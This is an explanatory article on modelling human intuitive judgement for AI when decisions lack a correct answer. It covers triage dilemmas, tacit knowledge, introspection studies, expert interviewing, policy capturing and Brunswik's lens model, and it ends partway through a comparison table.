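# Modelling human intuitive judgement for AI when there is no clearly correct answer

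## Intuitive judgement and decisions without a right answer

Intuitive judgement is a decision or evaluation that a person reaches quickly, without steps they can report. Medics, editors and research funders rely on it daily, and many of their decisions have no answer that anyone could later look up or prove correct. Modelling intuitive judgement means building a system that predicts, imitates or improves on their decisions. Today the system is often a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers use the term "judge" for the person whose decisions they model.

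Medical triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, supplies many of the test cases. In one, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are more serious, and the medic can treat only one of them first. A medic who goes by severity treats the thief, but another, equally experienced, may feel that the person who got hurt while helping has the better claim. Examining the casualties further would not show either medic to be wrong. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, gave the case to a language model, which chose the thief without further guidance and the other casualty when told to give great weight to moral merit. A triage protocol might settle the matter by severity, but people differ on whether to follow protocol in such a case.

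### Knowing more than one can tell

Intuitive judgement relies on tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully state. Paramedics in the focus groups of *Defining major trauma* described recognising badly injured patients by gut instinct built up from experience. One thought this instinct was right nine times out of ten. Expert clinicians interviewed for *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients* also decided largely by recognition, and often mentioned visual signs of bleeding that nobody had measured. Incomplete feedback was one of the things that made their decisions hard, which is a reason to treat the paramedic's nine in ten as an impression rather than a measured accuracy rate.

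The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but cannot explain how. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain why computers had taken over some kinds of work and not others. An ordinary program carries out steps that a programmer has written down. Bookkeeping and much clerical work can be written down this way, but nobody can list all the steps, branches and exceptions involved in choosing a treatment for a cancer patient or writing a persuasive legal brief.

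Ten years later, Autor (2024) argued in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI had reversed this. A system that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rule, and Autor called AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". But the examples must come with an answer. For a photograph of a face, the answer is a name, which is either correct or incorrect. For the thief and the bystander, the only available answer is what some medic chose, so the system learns that medic's choice.

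Psychologists often describe intuition as the faster of two kinds of thinking. Fast thinking is automatic and takes in many features of a situation at once. Slow thinking works through steps in order, takes effort and produces reasons that the person can report. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the distinction widely known. In practice the two mix, because steps that a learner takes deliberately become automatic with experience. The speed of a judgement also doesn't determine whether it has a right answer. Recognising a face takes an instant, yet there is a right answer, which people sometimes get plainly wrong. A committee can deliberate for months over who should receive scarce organs and still not reach an answer that anyone could check.

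### Three ways in which a right answer can be missing

Ground truth is an answer, independent of a judgement, that can be used to check whether the judgement is right. For example, a biopsy provides the ground truth for a doctor's reading of a scan. Ground truth can be missing because the answer comes too late or never comes, because it depends on values, or because the answer is how people respond.

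Whether a research idea deserves funding depends on what happens when someone carries it out, which stays unknown for ideas that nobody funds. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out 43 ideas about language technology, 19 from human experts and 24 from a language model. Each idea was assigned at random to a researcher, who spent about a hundred hours on it on average. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects. In most cases, the scores given before the work only weakly predicted the scores given after it. On a ten-point scale, the model's ideas lost about 2.0 points overall and the experts' ideas about 0.6. The later scores only partly show whether an idea deserved funding, since they are also opinions, formed on reading a short paper, and some ideas take a decade to prove their worth.

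Few researchers have the time to wait or the money to pay, so they use proxies. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learns from citations which ideas are likely to have lasting impact. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI agents' proposals with what human researchers in the area went on to pursue. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of this standard, though they were better at finding the community's directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. Both proxies measure where a field put its attention, so an agent that spotted a good problem everyone else had overlooked would get little credit under either.

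Values are the trouble where competent people agree on the facts and still act differently. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, analyse emergency care in this way. Suppose a clinician gives a patient probability *p* of needing the emergency department, and regards a missed emergency as *r* times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Keeping the patient at home then has an expected cost of *p* × *r*, and referring the patient has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is the better choice when *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as

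*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*).

A clinician for whom *r* is 10 refers patients above about 9%, and one for whom *r* is 5 refers them above about 17%. If they agree that a patient is at 12%, the first refers the patient and the second does not. Yamin and colleagues hold that no single weighing is correct everywhere, because different ones may be reasonable for a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight. The facts are not always settled either. In 384 of the 960 case descriptions in Yamin and colleagues' original set, physicians were sure that the patient needed urgent attention but unsure whether that meant the emergency department at once.

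No single ratio captures everything that matters in choosing whom to treat first. According to *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), health professionals disagree because they differ in how they weigh urgency, the years of life that treatment might save and its cost to society. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built 62 triage scenarios around six considerations: following protocol, treating people alike, avoiding risk, staying with the current patient, rewarding moral merit and doing the most good overall. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios so that the options would differ, usually on one consideration at a time, whereas real casualties are likely to differ on several at once.

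Poems pose a different difficulty because their quality may consist only in how readers respond to them. On that view, the responses are the truth, but they differ between readers. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024), non-expert readers preferred AI poems to those of well-known poets. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares such results with studies in which literary experts consistently favoured human writing, and disputes the assumption that averaging a group's ratings gives an objective measure of quality.

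*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that trained and general readers disagreed about writing quality. In one experiment, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared short passages imitating celebrated authors, without knowing which were by trained writers and which were by AI models. The trained readers strongly preferred the quality of the human passages (an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human passages). The general readers preferred the AI passages (1.82), and neither group could point to a mistake in the other's judgement.

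Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text may also affect their judgement. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) showed unlabelled Czech verse to 126 native speakers, who guessed correctly whether it was by a human or an AI 45.8% of the time. Readers gave lower ratings to verse they thought was by an AI, although the AI verse was rated at least as highly as the human verse on average. Because the readers made their own guesses, the experiment doesn't establish whether suspecting AI lowered their ratings or disliking the verse made them suspect AI. If suspicion does lower ratings, the same words will be rated differently depending on who readers think wrote them, and anyone who wants to treat ratings as the truth must decide whether readers should know who wrote the text.

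A single decision can lack a right answer for several of these reasons at once, and the working definition used by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, allows for that. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announced a triage program called In the Moment, program manager Matt Turek called a decision difficult if it has no right answer, if people trusted to make it would choose differently, and if they have to choose quickly, without being sure of the facts and with values that pull in different directions. Disagreement alone would be too weak a test, since doctors also disagree about diagnoses that a biopsy later settles. The lack of agreement also affects how AI can be tested, according to Turek, because the usual methods require people to agree first on the right outcomes in order to create the ground truth. In DARPA's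 *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek added that such decisions would probably need methods that do not depend mainly on training data, a more cautious view of learning from examples than Autor's. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) extends this interest from triage to cyber defence and excludes tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. The definition suits emergencies better than grant decisions, and it hardly applies to poems.

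### Four goals for a model of judgement

When there is no correct answer, developers have to decide what they want from a model. They may want it to **predict** what people will decide, including their inconsistencies and prejudices, or to **agree** with people about as well as people agree with one another. The second goal is looser, because a model can stay within the range of expert opinion without matching any particular expert. DARPA took this idea from medical imaging, where researchers consider an algorithm comparable to humans if its outlines of an organ fall within the spread of outlines that experts draw over many trials.

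Another aim is for people to **accept** the model's decisions. DARPA planned to measure this by showing triage professionals decisions without revealing whether a human or an algorithm had made them, then asking which decision-maker they would delegate to. Finally, developers may want a model to **improve** on human judgement. For this they need a standard other than the judgements themselves, such as a later outcome or a principle that the judges endorse but apply inconsistently.

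A system can succeed at one of these and fail at another, as the research ideas that Si and colleagues tested illustrate. Before anyone had carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the language model's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 and the experts' ideas 4.6. After the work was done, the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. A funder who relied on a perfect prediction of the first reviews would therefore have backed the group that did worse. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be chance, although the steeper fall in scores for the language model's ideas was statistically significant. A system that foresaw the reversal would have done badly at predicting the first reviewers, and they might well have rejected its advice.

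### Training methods and a measure of agreement

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on the complete works of one author at a time. The trained readers, who had strongly preferred human passages, now leaned towards the AI passages when judging writing quality, with an estimated 58% chance of choosing them. General readers had an estimated 70% chance of doing so.

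In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. When no rule can supply the score, developers often use a reward model trained to score outputs as people would. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, for example, the model that learned from citations scores research ideas, and those scores are used to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model's proposals were judged to have more potential than those of strong competitors, but this does not show that they would succeed.

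A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Hu and colleagues found that their models generally performed better when asked for an explanation before choosing. However, the written reasoning may not be what produced the choice.

Kappa measures how far judges agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

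κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two readers who each pick either of two passages half the time will agree on 50% of pairs by luck, and if they actually agree on 70%, kappa is 0.4. In the first round of comparisons by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the trained readers reached 0.41 on writing quality, while the general readers reached 0.08, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 54% of pairs. A kappa that low can come from careless readers or from sincere differences of taste, and the number alone does not distinguish them. It is also compatible with a shared leaning: the general readers as a group clearly favoured the AI passages, even though any two of them hardly agreed on which passage in a given pair was better.

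## Why people cannot say how they decide

Much of the knowledge that medics and editors use to make judgements is tacit, so asking them how they decide and writing down the answer often fails as a way to model their judgement.

### How experience turns into judgement

In the 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that looked random but followed an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules about which letter could follow which. He then told participants that the rules existed and asked which new strings obeyed them. They did better than chance, although they could not state the rules. Reber called this implicit learning.

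It is less clear what they had learned. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) points to later experiments in which people seem to have judged new strings by their resemblance to whole strings they remembered, or by small rules they had picked up about parts of strings. Someone who sorts strings this way cannot state the grammar because they never learned it. Similarly, an editor who turns down a manuscript because it resembles others that disappointed may have no criteria to report, but might be able to name the earlier manuscripts.

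Chess shows how large a memory for examples can become. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters generally spotted the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often never considered them. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon described this skill as a form of perception. A master who saw a position from a real game for a few seconds could put most of the pieces back, but did hardly any better than weaker players when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon estimated that masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains that these patterns let a master find a good move without calculating every possibility, and adopts Simon's later definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this view, a master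 recognises a strong move in much the same way as a child recognises a dog. The child also relies on real features, but cannot list them.

Recognising a situation is not yet deciding what to do about it. In the 1980s Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco studied how commanders of firefighting crews choose under time pressure. They expected the commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare them. Instead, the commanders usually thought of only one. Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes the process as follows:

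1. The situation resembles a familiar type, and the resemblance brings a plausible action to mind.
2. The commander imagines carrying out the action in this particular building.
3. If it seems to work, the commander acts. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it.
4. If the flaw has no easy remedy, the commander turns to the next most plausible action and imagines that.

The search ends at the first acceptable action, which may not be the best one. Researchers have since found the same pattern in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations.

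Under this model, experts should be able to report some parts of a decision but not others. Imagining an action takes deliberate effort, so a commander may remember doing it. The recognition that brought the action to mind is automatic, and the commander is aware only of its result. The commander also cannot say why they rejected an alternative that never came to mind, although they may give a reason if asked. Peterson (2026) notes in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise* that experts often deny making decisions and say they are just following procedure. Peterson compares this to turning across traffic at a busy junction. The driver must judge when to brake, how far to pull forward and when to go, while watching pedestrians and oncoming cars, but after years of practice it feels like doing the obvious thing.

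The model fits some decisions better than others. A commander who imagines sending a crew up a staircase may foresee it collapsing and so have reason to reconsider. A medic choosing between an injured thief and an injured bystander can imagine treating either one successfully, so checking whether treatment would work does not settle the choice. If one choice still feels wrong, the feeling must come from something else, and the medic may also be unable to say what.

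### Explaining a choice after making it

People rarely answer "I don't know" when asked why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that the fluent answers people give come mostly from a theory about what usually causes such a choice, rather than from observing their own thinking. People report whatever cause the theory makes plausible, so their reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither.

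In the best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) gives the shares choosing each pair, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

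Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors with other kinds of judgement. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, then asked them questions whose answers the pairs might suggest. For example, memorising "ocean" and "moon" might lead a student to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the related answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked the teacher's accent, appearance and mannerisms, which were the same in both. They insisted that these traits had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike of the teacher had made them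 dislike the traits.

In one of the experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage describing the mess in the baby's crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected students, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Readers who explain why a scene was moving may therefore be making the same guess that anyone would make. For literature, developers often have only readers' explanations to go on, and a model trained on them could learn what readers believe about good writing but not what actually moves them.

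Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these experiments. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some participants may have been right that another influence mattered more than the one being tested, and some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

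### How much of this is unconscious?

Newell and Shanks suggest another reading of the stocking experiment, in which shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. With identical stockings, that rule leads to the pair on the right. The shoppers would then have been telling the truth when they said they chose on quality, because they had compared quality. Position would have affected their choice only by setting the order of comparison, just as the day of the week does when someone views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. The interviewers did not ask whether the shoppers had compared the pairs in sequence, so they could not show that the shoppers were unaware of how they had decided. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the experiment tested whether people knew the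 psychological causes of their decision-making, whereas introspection concerns the process itself.

Position does not always have this effect. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kühberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found a preference for the rightmost object in only one spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues found that diners in a Japanese cafeteria took about 129 pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin for every 66 from the left, but an earlier study of Californian supermarkets had found a preference for the middle. In a mock shop, Nakajima and other colleagues had put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant so that they would pick up goods with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using their left took 63% from the leftmost. This suggests that position can influence choices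 in several ways, and that the stocking study alone cannot establish what people know about their own minds. It does not refute the left-to-right account, because reaching for goods is a different task from judging stockings.

In a gambling experiment, how much players could say about their choices depended heavily on how they were asked. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose $25 a card on average after penalties, while the other two pay $50 and gain $25 on average. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to favour the good decks before they knew which ones were good. They had asked players open questions, such as what they knew about the game. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players to rate each deck, estimate its winnings and name the one deck they would keep. After 20 cards, 85% named a good deck. With the open questions,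 no player in the original study had shown such knowledge before the thirtieth card. According to Newell and Shanks, the early preference in the original study was not statistically significant.

Newell and Shanks conclude from results like these that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. They similarly argue that the weights people say they give to information differ from the weights that best fit their decisions partly because of how researchers asked. They also reject Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their own choices no better than an observer could, because later studies found that people had an advantage.

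Others think Newell and Shanks go too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence of unconscious influences is only as good as the measure of awareness, but argue that Newell and Shanks understate that evidence and overlook reasons to expect that a mind will use some information it cannot report. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warn against concluding that unconscious influences do not exist. The nurses and firefighters that Kahneman and Klein discuss fit this middle position, because their skill requires a large memory and fast recognition but not a second, unconscious reasoning system.

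The theory of unconscious thought proposed that people can reason about a choice without being aware of it. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues gave people a long list of facts about several cars and asked them to choose the best. Of those who first worked on an unrelated puzzle for a few minutes, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent that time thinking about the cars. The researchers argued that unconscious thought can weigh more information than conscious thought, and newspapers passed on the advice to stop deliberating about complex choices.

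Later experiments disagreed. A meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) by supporters of the theory found a small average benefit from distraction, which was larger under certain conditions. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested distraction under those conditions. They showed 399 students twelve facts about each of four cars or four flats. Each student made one choice after three minutes of word puzzles and another after thinking about the options. Distraction brought no advantage. The researchers also combined the earlier studies and found that the positive results came only from small ones, in which a chance difference between groups can easily look like an effect. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no significant benefit for medical decisions either. Newell and Shanks describe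 a study of diagnosis in which structured deliberation raised experienced doctors' accuracy on complex cases by half compared with answering at once, although it made novices worse.

These experiments also had to create a right answer, which shoppers would not normally have. The best car was the one with the most desirable features, and in the 2006 study cup holders counted as much as fuel economy. Marius Usher and colleagues avoided this in 2011 by asking each person beforehand how much they cared about each feature and building the options to match. Almost 70% of the distracted participants then chose the option that suited them best, against fewer than 30% of those who deliberated. This is the strongest result in the theory's favour. However, no group chose immediately, so the distraction may not have helped at all. Deliberating may instead have made choices worse, which can happen when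 people have to explain a choice.

### Interviewing experts

People who built expert systems ran into this problem in practice. Expert systems, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, were programs that applied hundreds of if-then rules to a specialist task. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran the program on cases. MYCIN, a Stanford program built this way to advise on treating serious infections, did well when specialists compared its advice with doctors' advice without knowing which was which. But getting rules from specialists was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, called it the field's bottleneck.

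An expert who works by recognition has no stored list of rules, so they have to compose one when an engineer interviews them to build a program. They are likely to begin with the textbook version. When the program gets a case wrong, the expert can see that the case is different and supply an exception, and the next unusual case needs another. Nisbett and Wilson's findings raise a worse possibility, that a rule sounds right to both expert and engineer but is not what the expert uses. A wrong diagnosis may expose such a rule, but when a decision has no right answer, the program can be compared only with the expert's own choices. An expert who has just stated a rule may feel some pressure to follow it, which could hide the error.

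To get better reports, psychologists developed the think-aloud protocol, in which an expert says whatever comes to mind while doing a task and is not asked for reasons. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended the method in the 1980s, arguing that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, but that asking for explanations makes them think about something else. The method works well for tasks with intermediate steps to report, such as long multiplication. It captures much less when the answer comes by recognition. For example, most people can't say how they remembered their mother's maiden name, only that it came to them.

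Klein and colleagues' critical decision method starts from a real incident in which the expert's experience made a difference. The expert tells the story, and the interviewer goes back over it to establish the order of events and find the points where it could have gone differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what they expected to happen next and what a less experienced colleague would have missed. The questions are about a remembered scene, so the expert does not have to state general rules. The researcher then infers the cues that experts use by comparing many incidents.

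Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this interview method in 1993 with nurses who cared for premature and sick newborns. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not say how. The interviews revealed a range of signs, including some that were not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on general medical knowledge to explain her judgement would have given the wrong explanation. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into training material for new staff.

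The nurses had left out the cues that made their judgement better than a textbook's. Experts also tend to leave out the decisions themselves, as the commanders did when they thought they were just following procedure. Careful interviewing can recover much of this. In a study of flight instructors cited by Newell and Shanks, structured interviews drew out policies that predicted the judgements of 12 out of 19 instructors better than statistical weights did. For the nurses, a blood test could also show whether a sign really went with infection. An interviewer who asks medics why they favoured the bystander over the thief has no such test, and can check only whether the reasons they give match their other choices.

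### When intuition deserves trust

A judgement can be good even if the person making it cannot explain it. Kahneman had long demonstrated errors of intuition and Klein had long studied its successes, so they expected to disagree when they began writing together. Instead, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

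Firefighting and the care of newborns both offer fairly reliable cues and feedback. Buildings give some warning before they collapse, and commanders soon find out whether they read the warning correctly. The price of a single share offers poor cues, because if public information could predict it, the price would already have moved. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, a good bet often loses, but good players win over many hands.

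Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt able to foresee how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he felt just as confident about each new candidate. Feedback can even strengthen a false intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patients' tongues, without handwashing in between, and so infected them. Their illness then seemed to confirm the intuition. The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from feedback in this way.

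Decisions without a right answer often don't meet the second condition. A research funder gets feedback late or, for rejected ideas, not at all. The feedback that does arrive may be misleading, because a grant pays for staff and equipment that help the chosen idea succeed. An editor hears from readers sooner and may become good at predicting what a particular readership will like. But the readers' response also reflects publicity and may not carry over to another readership.

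When a decision is hard because of the values involved, people can get fast feedback and still learn nothing about the point in dispute. The medic who treats the thief first soon learns whether both casualties survived, but neither outcome shows whether the bystander had the better claim to treatment. Colleagues may approve or object, but from this the medic mainly learns what they would have done. Kahneman and Klein say that field researchers often identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, but they themselves require evidence that the reputation reflects real performance. A fire captain's colleagues can see how far the fire spread, but medics who admire a colleague's sense of who deserves treatment have no comparable evidence that it is sound.

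A person can also be an expert in one part of a decision and not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among court judges, college admissions officers and personnel selectors. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists. A medic may have had years of clear feedback on how quickly a bleeding patient will deteriorate, and none on how much moral merit should count. Choosing whom to treat can involve both judgements, and the medic may feel equally sure of each.

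Replacing the medic with an algorithm would not remove the difficulty. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building an algorithm that can replace human judgement include a reliable, measurable outcome to fit it to. Without that outcome, the algorithm can only be fitted to the medic's own decisions, which mix skill with untested convictions.

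## Estimating what a person weighs from the decisions they make

A researcher who collects enough of a medic's decisions can estimate how much each consideration counted, even if the medic cannot say how they decide. Psychologists call this policy capturing. The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using linear models to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind", as Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

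### Fitting weights to decisions

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a procedure for estimating how much weight a person gives to different pieces of information. The researcher chooses the pieces of information about a case that may influence the decision, called cues, and expresses each one as a number. The judge then judges many cases. A linear regression finds the weights for which the weighted sum of the cues comes closest to those judgements. These weights are called the judge's "policy".

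Suppose a medic rates 60 imaginary casualties for priority, from 0 to 100. Each description gives the severity of the injury (0 to 10), the chance of survival with treatment (0 to 10), and whether the person got hurt while helping someone else (1 for yes, 0 for no). The regression might produce

priority = 10 + 5 × severity + 2 × survival + 8 × helping.

A thief with a severity of 7 and a survival score of 6 gets a total of 57. A bystander with the same survival score, a severity of 6 and an injury suffered while helping gets 60, so this medic would probably treat the bystander first. At a severity of 5, the bystander would get 55 and the thief would go first. Getting hurt while helping is worth 1.6 points of severity to this medic, who may never have put it into words. If the medic chooses between pairs of casualties instead of rating them, a logistic regression can estimate the weights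 by turning the difference between two totals into the probability that the medic chooses one casualty over the other.

The medic almost certainly doesn't do this arithmetic. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", meaning they reproduce the judgements without describing the mental steps behind them.

The number of cases affects how far we can trust the weights. Dawes advises 15 to 20 cases for every cue, because with fewer, regression weights often predict new cases worse than equal weights do. For three cues, the medic would need to judge 45 to 60 casualties. For ten, the medic would need to judge 150 to 200, and may get tired or bored before the end. In the studies combined in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), people made an average of 88 judgements each.

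The researcher must also decide how strongly the cues should be correlated. Among real casualties, severe injuries usually come with a poor chance of survival. If the imaginary casualties follow the same pattern closely, the regression can't easily separate the effects of the two cues on the medic's decisions. Combining every severity with every chance of survival solves that problem but creates strange patients, such as one with the worst possible injury who is nearly certain to live, and the medic may judge them differently from real ones. Karelaia and Hogarth found that 62% of laboratory studies used uncorrelated cues, while every field study had some correlation between cues. Correlated cues also let people rely on one cue in one case and a different cue in the next, which a single set of weights cannot represent.

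To measure how consistent the medic is, it helps to show some cases twice, far enough apart that the medic does not remember them. If the same casualty gets 57 one day and 70 another, no fixed rule could predict both ratings. Without repeats, a poor fit could mean either that the medic is inconsistent or that the medic is consistently following a rule that a weighted sum cannot express.

### The lens model

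Fitted weights describe a judge but don't show whether the judge is any good. When an outcome is available, researchers can find out with a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed by the early 1950s. Brunswik thought of the cues as a lens between the judge and something the judge cannot see directly, such as whether a patient will survive. One regression predicts the judgements from the cues, and another predicts the outcomes from the same cues. The lens model equation, in the form Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, connects the two:

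*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All five terms are correlations, for which 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

- *r*ₐ is the judge's achievement, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
- *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
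- *G* is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weighs the cues much as the outcomes depend on them.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero when the judge picks up something real that the weighted sums miss, such as a telling combination of cues or a sign that nobody wrote down.

Suppose a medic is predicting how well patients will recover, with *G* = 0.9, *R*ₑ = 0.7, *R*ₛ = 0.8 and *C* = 0. The medic's achievement is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. A formula that uses the weights fitted to the medic's own judgements applies them identically every time, so *R*ₛ becomes 1 and achievement rises to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Fitting the formula requires no data on how well the patients recovered. The whole gain comes from removing the effects of tiredness, distraction and mood.

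A medic who notices things that the formula misses can do as well as the model. With these numbers, the two square roots are about 0.71 and 0.60, so if *C* were 0.3 instead of 0, the second half of the equation would add about 0.13, enough for the medic to match the model.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

A model therefore beats the judge it is based on if the judge loses more accuracy through inconsistency than they gain from what a weighted sum leaves out. Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The outcome was each patient's actual diagnosis, psychotic or neurotic. Clinicians believed that telling the two apart required reading patterns across the scores, so a weighted sum should have done badly.

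The model nevertheless predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician it was based on in 25 of the 29 comparisons, though the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. The clinicians picked up a little that the weighted sums missed (*C* averaged 0.08), but their inconsistency (*R*ₛ averaged 0.77) reduced their accuracy by more than this added. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patient profiles and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

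The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings did better still, reaching 0.35. Modelling that average did not improve it, probably because averaging had already cancelled out most of the inconsistency. A formula derived from the diagnoses themselves reached 0.44, higher than the best clinician's 0.39. A developer who has outcomes to learn from therefore has little reason to model the judge. Modelling one person is most useful when outcomes are missing and asking a large panel about every case would cost too much.

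Karelaia and Hogarth found the same advantage across 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, though they count 249 tasks in the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008). People achieved 0.55 on average, against an estimated 0.64 for models of them. The component averages were 0.81 for matching, 0.79 for predictability, 0.80 for consistency and 0.05 for *C*. The estimate for the models is probably too high, since it comes from the same cases used to fit them. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also objects that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other features of study design, which may have distorted their estimates.

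The models' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise or a chance to learn the task, when the cues overlapped, and when judges had to find or estimate the cues themselves. These conditions are common in emergency medicine, so the average advantage, which comes mostly from laboratory tasks (208 of the 259), may overstate what a model would gain there. In tasks with more than three cues, people achieved 0.62 when they had to work out the cues themselves and 0.46 when an experimenter supplied them. A model built on textbook cues, for example, would have missed some of the signs that the nurses caring for newborns relied on.

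### Why the exact weights may hardly matter

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested whether a model of a judge works because it captures how much weight the judge gives each cue. They compared such models with formulas that drew the weights at random but kept the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and giving them equal weight. The table gives the average correlation with the outcome in four of the tasks that Dawes reports.

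| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' first-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
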